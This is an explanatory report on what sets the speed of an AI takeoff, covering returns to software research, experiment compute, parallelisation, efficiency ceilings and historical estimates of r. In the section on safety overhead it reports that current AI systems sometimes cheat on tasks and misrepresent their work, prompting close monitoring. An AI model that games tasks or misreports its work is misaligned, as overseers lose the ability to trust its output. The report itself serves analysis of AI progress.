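# What sets the speed of an AI takeoff: returns to software research, experiment compute, physical automation, secrecy and rivalry

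## What takeoff speed means and which factors are thought to set it

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Their research produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. Progress speeds up if each round of this loop brings a larger gain than the last or takes less time. If the gains shrink or the rounds take longer, progress can slow even if AI systems do all the work.

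Loops of this sort are common in technology. Better computer chips, for instance, power better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give that example and argue that AI may differ in how much of the next round the machines contribute. As AI systems replace people on more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next one. (The paper has 22 authors, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.)

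*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes disagreement over what the growing use of AI inside AI companies means. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new AI systems) is on its way. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools that programmers have always used.

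### Good's argument and what it left open

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good expected the first such machine before 2000 but gave no figure for how fast the explosion would go.

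Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise and found that its formal conclusion contains no claim about time. Concluding that superintelligence will follow quickly requires another premise, such as that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. The argument also assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis.

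He also shows how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, which allows only 2.5% in the one after. The machines keep improving forever, but their total gain is only about 21%. In an older argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the entire infinite series fits into four years, though physics would stop it well before the end. Machines improve machines in both cases, and only the assumed returns differ. Good's argument gives no way to choose between them.

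Economists have since made the same objection. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that full automation may not lead to an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop runs into a bottleneck. They use "explosion" to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean something much weaker, years of progress compressed into months or less. Most of the debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

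### What goes into AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues' model has two main steps. First, research labour and experiment compute produce better methods. Second, those methods, together with training compute and data, produce a more capable AI system.

Research labour once came only from people but now includes AI systems, which need computing power to run (inference compute). Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished product. Training compute is used in the final run that produces the finished model. Data includes the text, demonstrations and practice problems the model learns from. At any one time, all three uses of compute draw on the same supply of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have less compute left to test their ideas.

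Data is the input most likely to differ between subjects. Chan and colleagues point out that in mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

Hardware progress means more or better chips, while software progress means getting more out of existing chips through better algorithms, code, training data and research management. Researchers often express software progress as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute.

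A company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, but better chips require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software gains could come especially quickly because physical manufacturing does not hold them back.

"Almost immediately" needs qualifying, because the improved model must first be trained, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. This limits how short the generation time can be, which is the time from an AI system to the improved successor it helped build. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training or by finding methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much these approaches can shorten generation time.

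In a slower feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI firms. They leave it out of their main calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Share of tasks, uplift and acceleration

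People arguing about whether a takeoff has begun often conflate three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI does, how much more productive it makes researchers, and how much AI progress has accelerated.

The share of tasks that AI does is the easiest measure to count, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. When AI writes 80% of a company's code, a level that Anthropic reports having passed, research may speed up by much less than five times, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent coding and 50 spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments to finish and working out what the results mean. If AI writes 80% of the code and this takes no time, coding falls from 50 days to 10 and the project from 100 days to 60, so the team works about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other work would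 still take 50 days, so the team would work at most twice as fast.

If a task makes up a fraction *p* of the work and AI makes that task *s* times as fast, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The work that AI does not speed up limits the overall speedup to 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes.

Uplift is how much more work a person or team does with AI than without it. This is closer to what matters, but it is hard to define precisely. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers about two versions. Speed uplift is the difference in how long tasks take. Value uplift depends on what the worker, the team or its leadership would find valuable. A researcher who has AI produce ten extra charts that nobody needed can report a large speed uplift, because the charts would have taken days by hand, but very little value uplift.

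Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capability improves than in a stated earlier period. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, a threefold acceleration would mean that every year brings as much improvement as the previous three years had brought. Uplift does not produce an equal acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on the tasks that people do, because labour is only one input to research. Extra research output may in turn produce less progress than it used to, if the easier discoveries have already been made.

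Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A field that triples its pace and then stays at that level has accelerated, but not in a self-sustaining way. A large acceleration can also happen before full automation. METR (2026), in a review of the R&D section of an Anthropic risk report, criticised the company's argument for missing this possibility.

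AI systems might improve very fast at tasks that are quick and easy to check, such as making training code more efficient, and much less at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capabilities, and consider an acceleration confined to the narrow ones more likely in the near term. Chalmers had earlier argued that abilities that help to build better systems reinforce themselves, while other abilities take part in the explosion only to the extent that they correlate with those. An estimate of takeoff speed therefore means little unless its author specifies which capability it tracks and the start and end points.

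### The factors

AI systems can develop better AI systems only if they can do the research involved. Controlled tests and measurements inside companies give some evidence of how much of it they can do. Six other factors affect how fast this feedback loop would then run.

Much of the theoretical debate is about the returns to software research. The usual measure, written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. High returns favour a fast takeoff. In the standard growth models, with research fully automated and compute fixed, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Other fields give some reason for caution, since steady progress in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware has required more and more researchers. For AI, economists estimate the returns by comparing the past growth of software efficiency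 with the growth of the research workforce. However, compute grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on the extra chips.

Experiment compute slows a takeoff because AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by trying it, and every trial uses chips. How much it slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. If more thinking can make up for fewer tests, automated labour may carry progress a long way on a fixed stock of chips. If it cannot, the additional AI researchers will have to wait for the same machines. Much also depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which the public data do not settle. The evidence on substitution so far is statistical and draws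 on how companies divided their resources between staff and compute as the relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cleaner test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but concede that it would be expensive.

Physical automation tends to make a takeoff faster, but its effect comes later. Software can get only so much performance out of a given chip, so a long acceleration eventually needs more hardware. AI that could design chips, run factories and build power plants would supply that hardware sooner. AI already helps with chip design. For the rest, the evidence is mainly engineering estimates of how long a factory or power station takes to build and which steps machines could take over. Local people can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in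 the first three months of 2026.

Secrecy may slow the field as a whole without necessarily slowing the leading company. Rivals have to rediscover what the leader does not publish, so the field may advance more slowly while the leader's advantage grows. Both effects are smaller if ideas leak quickly. The time other developers take to match the leading systems gives some indication of how quickly ideas leak, as do the reports that companies choose or have to make. Companies also use their newest systems internally first, so research could become largely automated before outsiders notice. Secrecy weakens the evidence on the other factors too. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes on running AI systems to do research, which is one of the most important inputs to their calculation.

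Safety overhead, the time, compute and staff that safety measures take from capability work, slows the loop. Companies or governments might require close monitoring of automated research, isolated computer networks for the riskiest work, or a cap on how much capability may rise in a given period. It is hard to tell how much of this overhead slows progress, because some checking would be needed anyway. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so even a company that wanted only fast progress would have to check much of their output. The relevant evidence is observational and consists of what companies spend on such measures and what happens to their schedules when they pause or restrict a system.

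Rivalry mostly speeds up a takeoff. A developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to automate its research sooner and to cut safety work that takes time, whereas one with a long lead can choose to use some of it for caution. But rivalry can also slow a takeoff, because competing projects split the available chips and repeat one another's experiments. Rivalry between states could slow it more sharply, since Chan and colleagues think a government that expects a rival's modest lead to become decisive might threaten or take preemptive action. The evidence on rivalry comes from how companies and governments have behaved under pressure so far, and from simulations and war games.

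## Theory: when a self-improving loop speeds up and when it fades

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in ordinary economies. It ties the pace of technological progress to the number of researchers and to how far technology has already come:

rate of change of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The equation's behavior depends on the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

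λ describes how well researchers work side by side. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in a year. In practice they duplicate one another's work and lose time to coordination, so economists usually set λ below 1. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a fixed group of researchers would raise the level of technology by the same percentage every year. But people tend to find the easy improvements first, so β is normally above zero and the same group achieves a smaller percentage gain each year.

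Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. In the equation, a constant rate of technological growth must equal λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technology across the whole economy, which makes the ratio about 0.31. With those values, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of about 1.25% a year. Jones explained past steady growth by proposing that better technology had supported a larger population, which supplied the extra researchers.

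### Replacing the researchers with software

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of that software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then the compute available to run them, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L*, and dividing both sides by *A* to get a growth rate, gives:

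growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

With compute fixed, *A* is the only variable on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant exponential rate. The returns to research effort, *r*, are therefore λ/β.

When *r* is 1.5, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency one and a half times, which multiplies the number of AI researchers by about 2.8, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. When *r* is 0.67, the same doubling multiplies the number of researchers by only 1.6, and the next one takes longer.

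Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses *r* differently, for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent of *A* in the rate of change. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 in this report and 1.2 in Ord's paper. The two are easy to confuse because both pass from fading to acceleration at exactly 1.

Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* is most convincing when *A* measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a system of a given ability needs to run. Chan and colleagues point out that *A* can also mean training efficiency, in which case a higher *A* produces more capable researchers, not more of them. The derivation then also has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord describes the inference-efficiency version as a labour explosion, since the AI systems don't become more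 intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that helped more.

The equation also leaves out the jump in labour when AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate this jump from how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a company can generate. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as current systems.

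With a λ of 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 63 times as fast. This jump could happen whether *r* is above or below 1. If *r* is below 1, the pace would then decline, but it might take a long time to return to where it started. Eth and Davidson also separate the two questions, first arguing that full automation would make progress much faster than today and then asking whether it would continue to accelerate.

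### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the second takes about 3.5 months. If the values of λ and β are swapped, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.67 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 4.6 months.

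| Number of doublings | Gain in efficiency | Months elapsed, *r* = 1.5 | Months elapsed, *r* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 23 | 81 |
| 15 | about 33,000-fold | 27 | 188 |

In the accelerating case, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 28 months, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. In the equation, infinitely many more doublings follow over the next three months, so efficiency reaches infinity at about 31 months. In the fading case, efficiency never stops rising, but its growth rate falls to half its original level after 27 months and to a quarter after 81 months.

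The first few doublings look much the same in both cases. After two doublings, they differ by about a month, which would be hard to detect in real data.

Chan and colleagues work a similar example, using averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their *r* is about 1.4, lower than the 1.5 used above, yet their acceleration is faster. This is because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. That difference is 0.39 in their example and 0.2 in the one above. Their λ of 1.40 is also unusual, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord caps λ at 1 in his statement of the equation.

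Progress can still be very rapid with an *r* below 1 if the research workforce also grows for another reason, such as a growing supply of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and a λ/β of only 0.31. It calculates that the general level of technology would rise about 50-fold in a decade, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

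### Rapid growth without infinity

The equation gives infinite software efficiency in month 31. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally, and most researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before then. But whether growth is heading towards infinity still matters, because it determines how much of the acceleration the equation places in the last few months.

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of *A* for the rate of change, and that it does not hold in general. If the rate of change is some other function *f*(*A*), each small gain takes time proportional to 1/*f*(*A*). Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the times for all the gains add up to a finite total.

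His main counterexample is a rate of change equal to *A* × log(*A*). The growth rate is then log(*A*), which rises as *A* does, so *A* grows faster than any exponential. But the successive doubling times do not add up to a finite total, so *A* is still finite at every date. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three.

Such a pattern could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case. Almost any duplication of work, or any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, would break the pattern. He writes that if the argument ended there, it would be something of an interesting footnote.

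### Generation time

His more important result comes from treating the loop as a series of steps. In the standard equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately, as if the generation time were zero.

If every generation takes the same time, only a finite number can occur before any given date. Each brings a finite gain, so capability cannot reach infinity by then, however large the gains become. Ord proves that reaching infinity by some date requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. It also requires the gains to add up without limit, although each can be smaller than the last.

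Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, and so on. A hundred generations take about five years and a million take about 14. The total time has no upper limit, so the gains can't add up to infinity in a finite time, however large they grow. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and quite small gains are enough to reach infinity. Solomonoff's loop of ever-faster computers reaches infinity for the same reason.

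Doubling time can fall while generation time stays the same. If each pass through a loop takes six months but multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks, while a company running the loop still produces two new systems a year.

Suppose that improvements in the worked example take effect only every three months, when a new system is ready. The first step brings the same 67% gain as the smooth equation gives over three months, and the percentage gain then rises with *A*^0.2 as before. After a year, efficiency is up about 12-fold in the smooth version and about 10-fold in the stepped version. After 30 months, it is up about 48 million-fold in the smooth version and about 3,500-fold in the stepped version. The stepped version stays finite past month 31, reaches about 15,000-fold at month 33 and continues to accelerate.

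The standard picture therefore needs little correction early on but a great deal near its formal limit. The condition for faster-than-exponential growth stays the same. Ord also stresses that a loop can be dangerous without reaching infinity or even changing the shape of the curve. For example, if AI made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could progressively speed up training runs and experiments, so acceleration could continue. Ord accepts that the generation time can fall by a substantial factor but thinks it is highly unlikely to approach zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work. But these loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying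 model stays the same. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

In Ord's own tentative picture, progress starts at the exponential rate set by human research. It accelerates while automation shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential once generations can get no shorter, and levels off as the software approaches its limits. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

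### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the standard equation is that it treats more researchers and better researchers as the same thing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

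In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Tasks can only partly make up for one another, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ (sigma), is below 1.

Consider what happens if only efficiency improves. AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but the company still has to wait for people to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour on the tasks that AI can do, research output cannot exceed the output of the human researchers alone multiplied by:

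1 / (share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, no task can make up for another, so automating half the tasks at most doubles output, as in the 100-day project where AI wrote all the code. With a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, automating half the tasks allows up to about six times the output, and automating 90% allows up to about 370 times. These limits are high, but they rise only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

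If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them. Suppose the company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 900 more. With no tasks automated, its output is that of 100 researchers. With half automated and a σ of 0.61, its output is that of about 420, because the people can concentrate on the other half. At 90% it reaches 1,000. Beyond that, only greater efficiency can raise output in this model, because the company is already making full use of its people and chips.

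An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *A* is again the general level of AI technology. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when *A* rises by 1%, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Tadepalli's conditions are:

λη > β, and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is that λ exceeds β. The capability condition is easier to meet when tasks substitute for one another more easily. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and σ at 0.61, each doubling of *A* would have to cut the tasks that still need people by at least about 17%, or by about 37% if σ were zero.

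When both conditions hold, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Progress then accelerates even though AI research never becomes fully automated. In the long run, its speed depends on whichever of the two gives the lower returns, so a breakthrough in the other has no lasting effect on how sharply progress accelerates. Tadepalli's rough calibration to historical data suggests that efficiency is more likely to give the lower returns.

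Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use a wider model that includes several research sectors and the economic output that pays for them. They too find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. In these models, how quickly AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks matters more than whether it can do a particular task this year.

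Tadepalli's model omits some things that could change the answer. Compute in the model is used only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments cannot slow progress. The model also cannot represent full automation, because some tasks always require humans. If an AI system chooses research directions better than any person, the model treats this only as greater efficiency at that task, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. And because the model has no generation time, accelerating growth always reaches infinity in finite time, the result Ord disputes.

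### How much research can run in parallel

In Jones's equation, λ reduces how much each extra researcher adds, but never to zero. If λ is 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a million makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, whatever the team's starting size. The equation therefore implies that enough researchers could make any improvement within a day.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make robots more cheaply in a factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, and each round depends on the one before.

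Two things limit how far AI research can run in parallel. First, some calculations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them. Second, AI researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find, which limits how many can work usefully at the same time.

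Trammell calls the tools that raise this limit parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the research effort available and the amount that the current tools can absorb. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research effort available, the standard result holds.
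- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

With fixed inputs, an explosion in this model therefore still requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer sufficient.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the related idea that AI researchers might divide up the easily shared work first. As their numbers grew, the remaining work would be harder to share, and λ would in effect fall. In the worked example, the acceleration would stop once λ dropped from 0.6 to 0.4.

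Automated researchers can all start with the same knowledge, without the years of education people need, and they can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. He also notes that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, for example by developing better judgement about which experiments to run. But copies of the same system tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

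Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

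### Ceilings on software efficiency

β makes progress harder as software improves but never brings it to an end. Ord notes that this is a by-product of using simple powers in the equation. A fixed set of chips can do only a finite amount of calculation, and any given task presumably needs some minimum amount. Chan and colleagues accordingly state that *r* must eventually fall below 1, while adding that nobody is sure how much progress is possible before then.

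The ceiling could affect the whole course of an acceleration. In the worked example, efficiency must rise 100,000-fold before progress reaches ten times its starting pace. If the ceiling were a 1,000-fold gain, the pace would peak at no more than about four times its starting level, after 23 months, and probably at less because returns would decline on the way there. With Chan and colleagues' values, a tenfold pace needs a gain of only about 360-fold, which is below the same ceiling.

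Lower ceilings may also limit progress temporarily. Ord observes that the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible software for the same compute. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people do not put into words. An AI system may also have weaknesses that stop it from finding the next improvement. Progress could then stall at a level that depends on where it started, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

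None of these papers gives a figure for the ceiling. Without one, a forecast of how long an acceleration would last rests on a guess, even if the estimate of its starting speed is well founded.

### Values that the models cannot supply

These models give conditions for acceleration, but the values of λ, β and the other quantities have to come from data. The models also show some of the reasons these values are hard to get.

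It is not obvious what *A* should measure, and whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks steady in Elo ratings, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same progress is exponential. Whether *A* reaches infinity depends less on the scale, although some measures can become infinite without much consequence. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, would become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

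The theory also calls for a measure of inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency instead. Nobody knows whether the returns to the two are similar.

A short run of data also can't establish where growth is heading. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would imply that it eventually reaches infinity, but Ord shows that a simple continuation of that pattern never does. He regards high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also checking whether those returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink.

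The equation may also fail when growth is very fast. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year. In the worked example, efficiency grows more than tenfold in the first year.

Finally, λ and β are hard to separate. When adding researchers produces disappointing results, they may be getting in each other's way or ideas may have become harder to find. Data on software and workforce growth can give the ratio of λ to β but not their individual values, and the ratio alone does not determine the speed. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, *r* would still be 1.5, but the pace would take about 54 months instead of 28 to reach ten times its starting level.

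## Historical data on the returns to software research

Researchers have so far tried to find out whether *r* is above 1 by comparing historical data on software efficiency and research effort. They usually measure efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed result, such as a certain accuracy at recognising images, and effort by the number of researchers in a field or the money spent on it.

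Suppose the compute needed for a certain test score halves every year, while the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. Over six years, efficiency doubles six times, a 64-fold gain. The workforce doubles four times, from 500 people to 8,000. Six doublings of efficiency for four doublings of effort make *r* 1.5. (Strictly, *r* refers to all the research ever done and not to the current headcount, but the two double about equally often once a workforce has grown exponentially for a long time.)

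The approach comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the US economy and to single fields, and estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. The theory borrows its growth equation from Jones. The research institute Epoch AI repeated the calculation and reports a value of about 0.25 in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* At 0.32, doubling all the research ever done raises the level of technology by only about 25%.

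Computer hardware has also needed more and more researchers, but chips improved so fast that the returns were still high. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They consider both figures somewhat too high, because costs also fell as chip factories gained experience and produced larger volumes. So *r* can be well above 1 even in a field where ideas are getting harder to find.

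Figures based on spending include equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower if only labour grows, as it would in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024) made the first of the software estimates that later papers rely on. They warn against estimating *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input, because this works only if both grow steadily. If a field doubled its workforce in one year and then stopped hiring, efficiency would keep rising while headcount stayed flat, and the division would give far too high an *r*. They found that this shortcut overstates the returns for computer chess, probably by a lot.

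Besiroglu and his co-authors could make a better estimate for chess, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how much playing strength each update adds. They converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Fitting Jones's equation to these data gave an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold, though the data do not rule out a value above it. They could not correct for possible reverse causation, where a run of promising ideas leads developers to test more.

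For four other fields, they had only the average growth rate of efficiency and a count of the people who had published relevant papers. They began with deliberately vague assumptions about the parameters and updated them using that growth rate. The table gives the results. The interval for chess comes from the standard error.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
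| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute for training | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | Running time | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Running time | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

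The best data come from computer chess, which has little in common with current AI research. The chess program that Epoch AI studied does not depend on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and neither do most SAT solvers or linear programming tools. Computer vision does use deep learning, but the estimate for that field rests on a single growth rate. Epoch AI put more weight on chess and concluded that an *r* above 1 was very plausible, but that the data were not strong evidence that software alone could drive explosive growth.

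Eth and Davidson put more weight on vision and argue that the true value of *r* is higher than 1.4. The estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, and counting these might double *r*. It also leaves out new abilities that efficiency does not capture, which might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

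Both adjustments are judgements. The evidence cited for the first is an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements are worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. Anthropic gave no reasoning for that number. Post-training also took research effort, so an analysis that counts its gains should also count its researchers.

Eth and Davidson also tried a rough check on algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though they call the assumptions questionable. Efficiency gains also varied widely between classes, and close to half barely improved.

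In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the Bayesian method from the 2024 paper to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and, for language models, 1.1 to 3.2.

These papers agree partly because they share data and methods. Ho also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Eth and Davidson draw heavily on its estimates, as does the later modelling in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Several papers with central values above 1 are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent measurements.

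### From these values to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues average the central values from Ho and Whitfill and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They assume that *r* stays at its estimated level and ignore any shortage of compute or data.

It also starts from the current pace and leaves out the jump in labour when AI takes over the research, which may make it too slow. But the unusually high λ may make it too fast. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years, and efficiency would first have to rise about a million-fold instead of about 360-fold. Ho and Whitfill's intervals also include values of *r* below 1 in two of the three fields.

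### How fast software efficiency has grown

A different estimate of efficiency growth can move *r* across the threshold. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together with an *r* of 1.4, that implies that research effort doubled about every 13 months. But OpenAI found that over part of the same period, training efficiency doubled only every 16 months. With the same growth in effort, that would make *r* about 0.8.

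Estimates for other fields vary even more. Eth and Davidson list OpenAI estimates of four and six months for machine translation, four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, though these came from rougher analyses of shorter periods.

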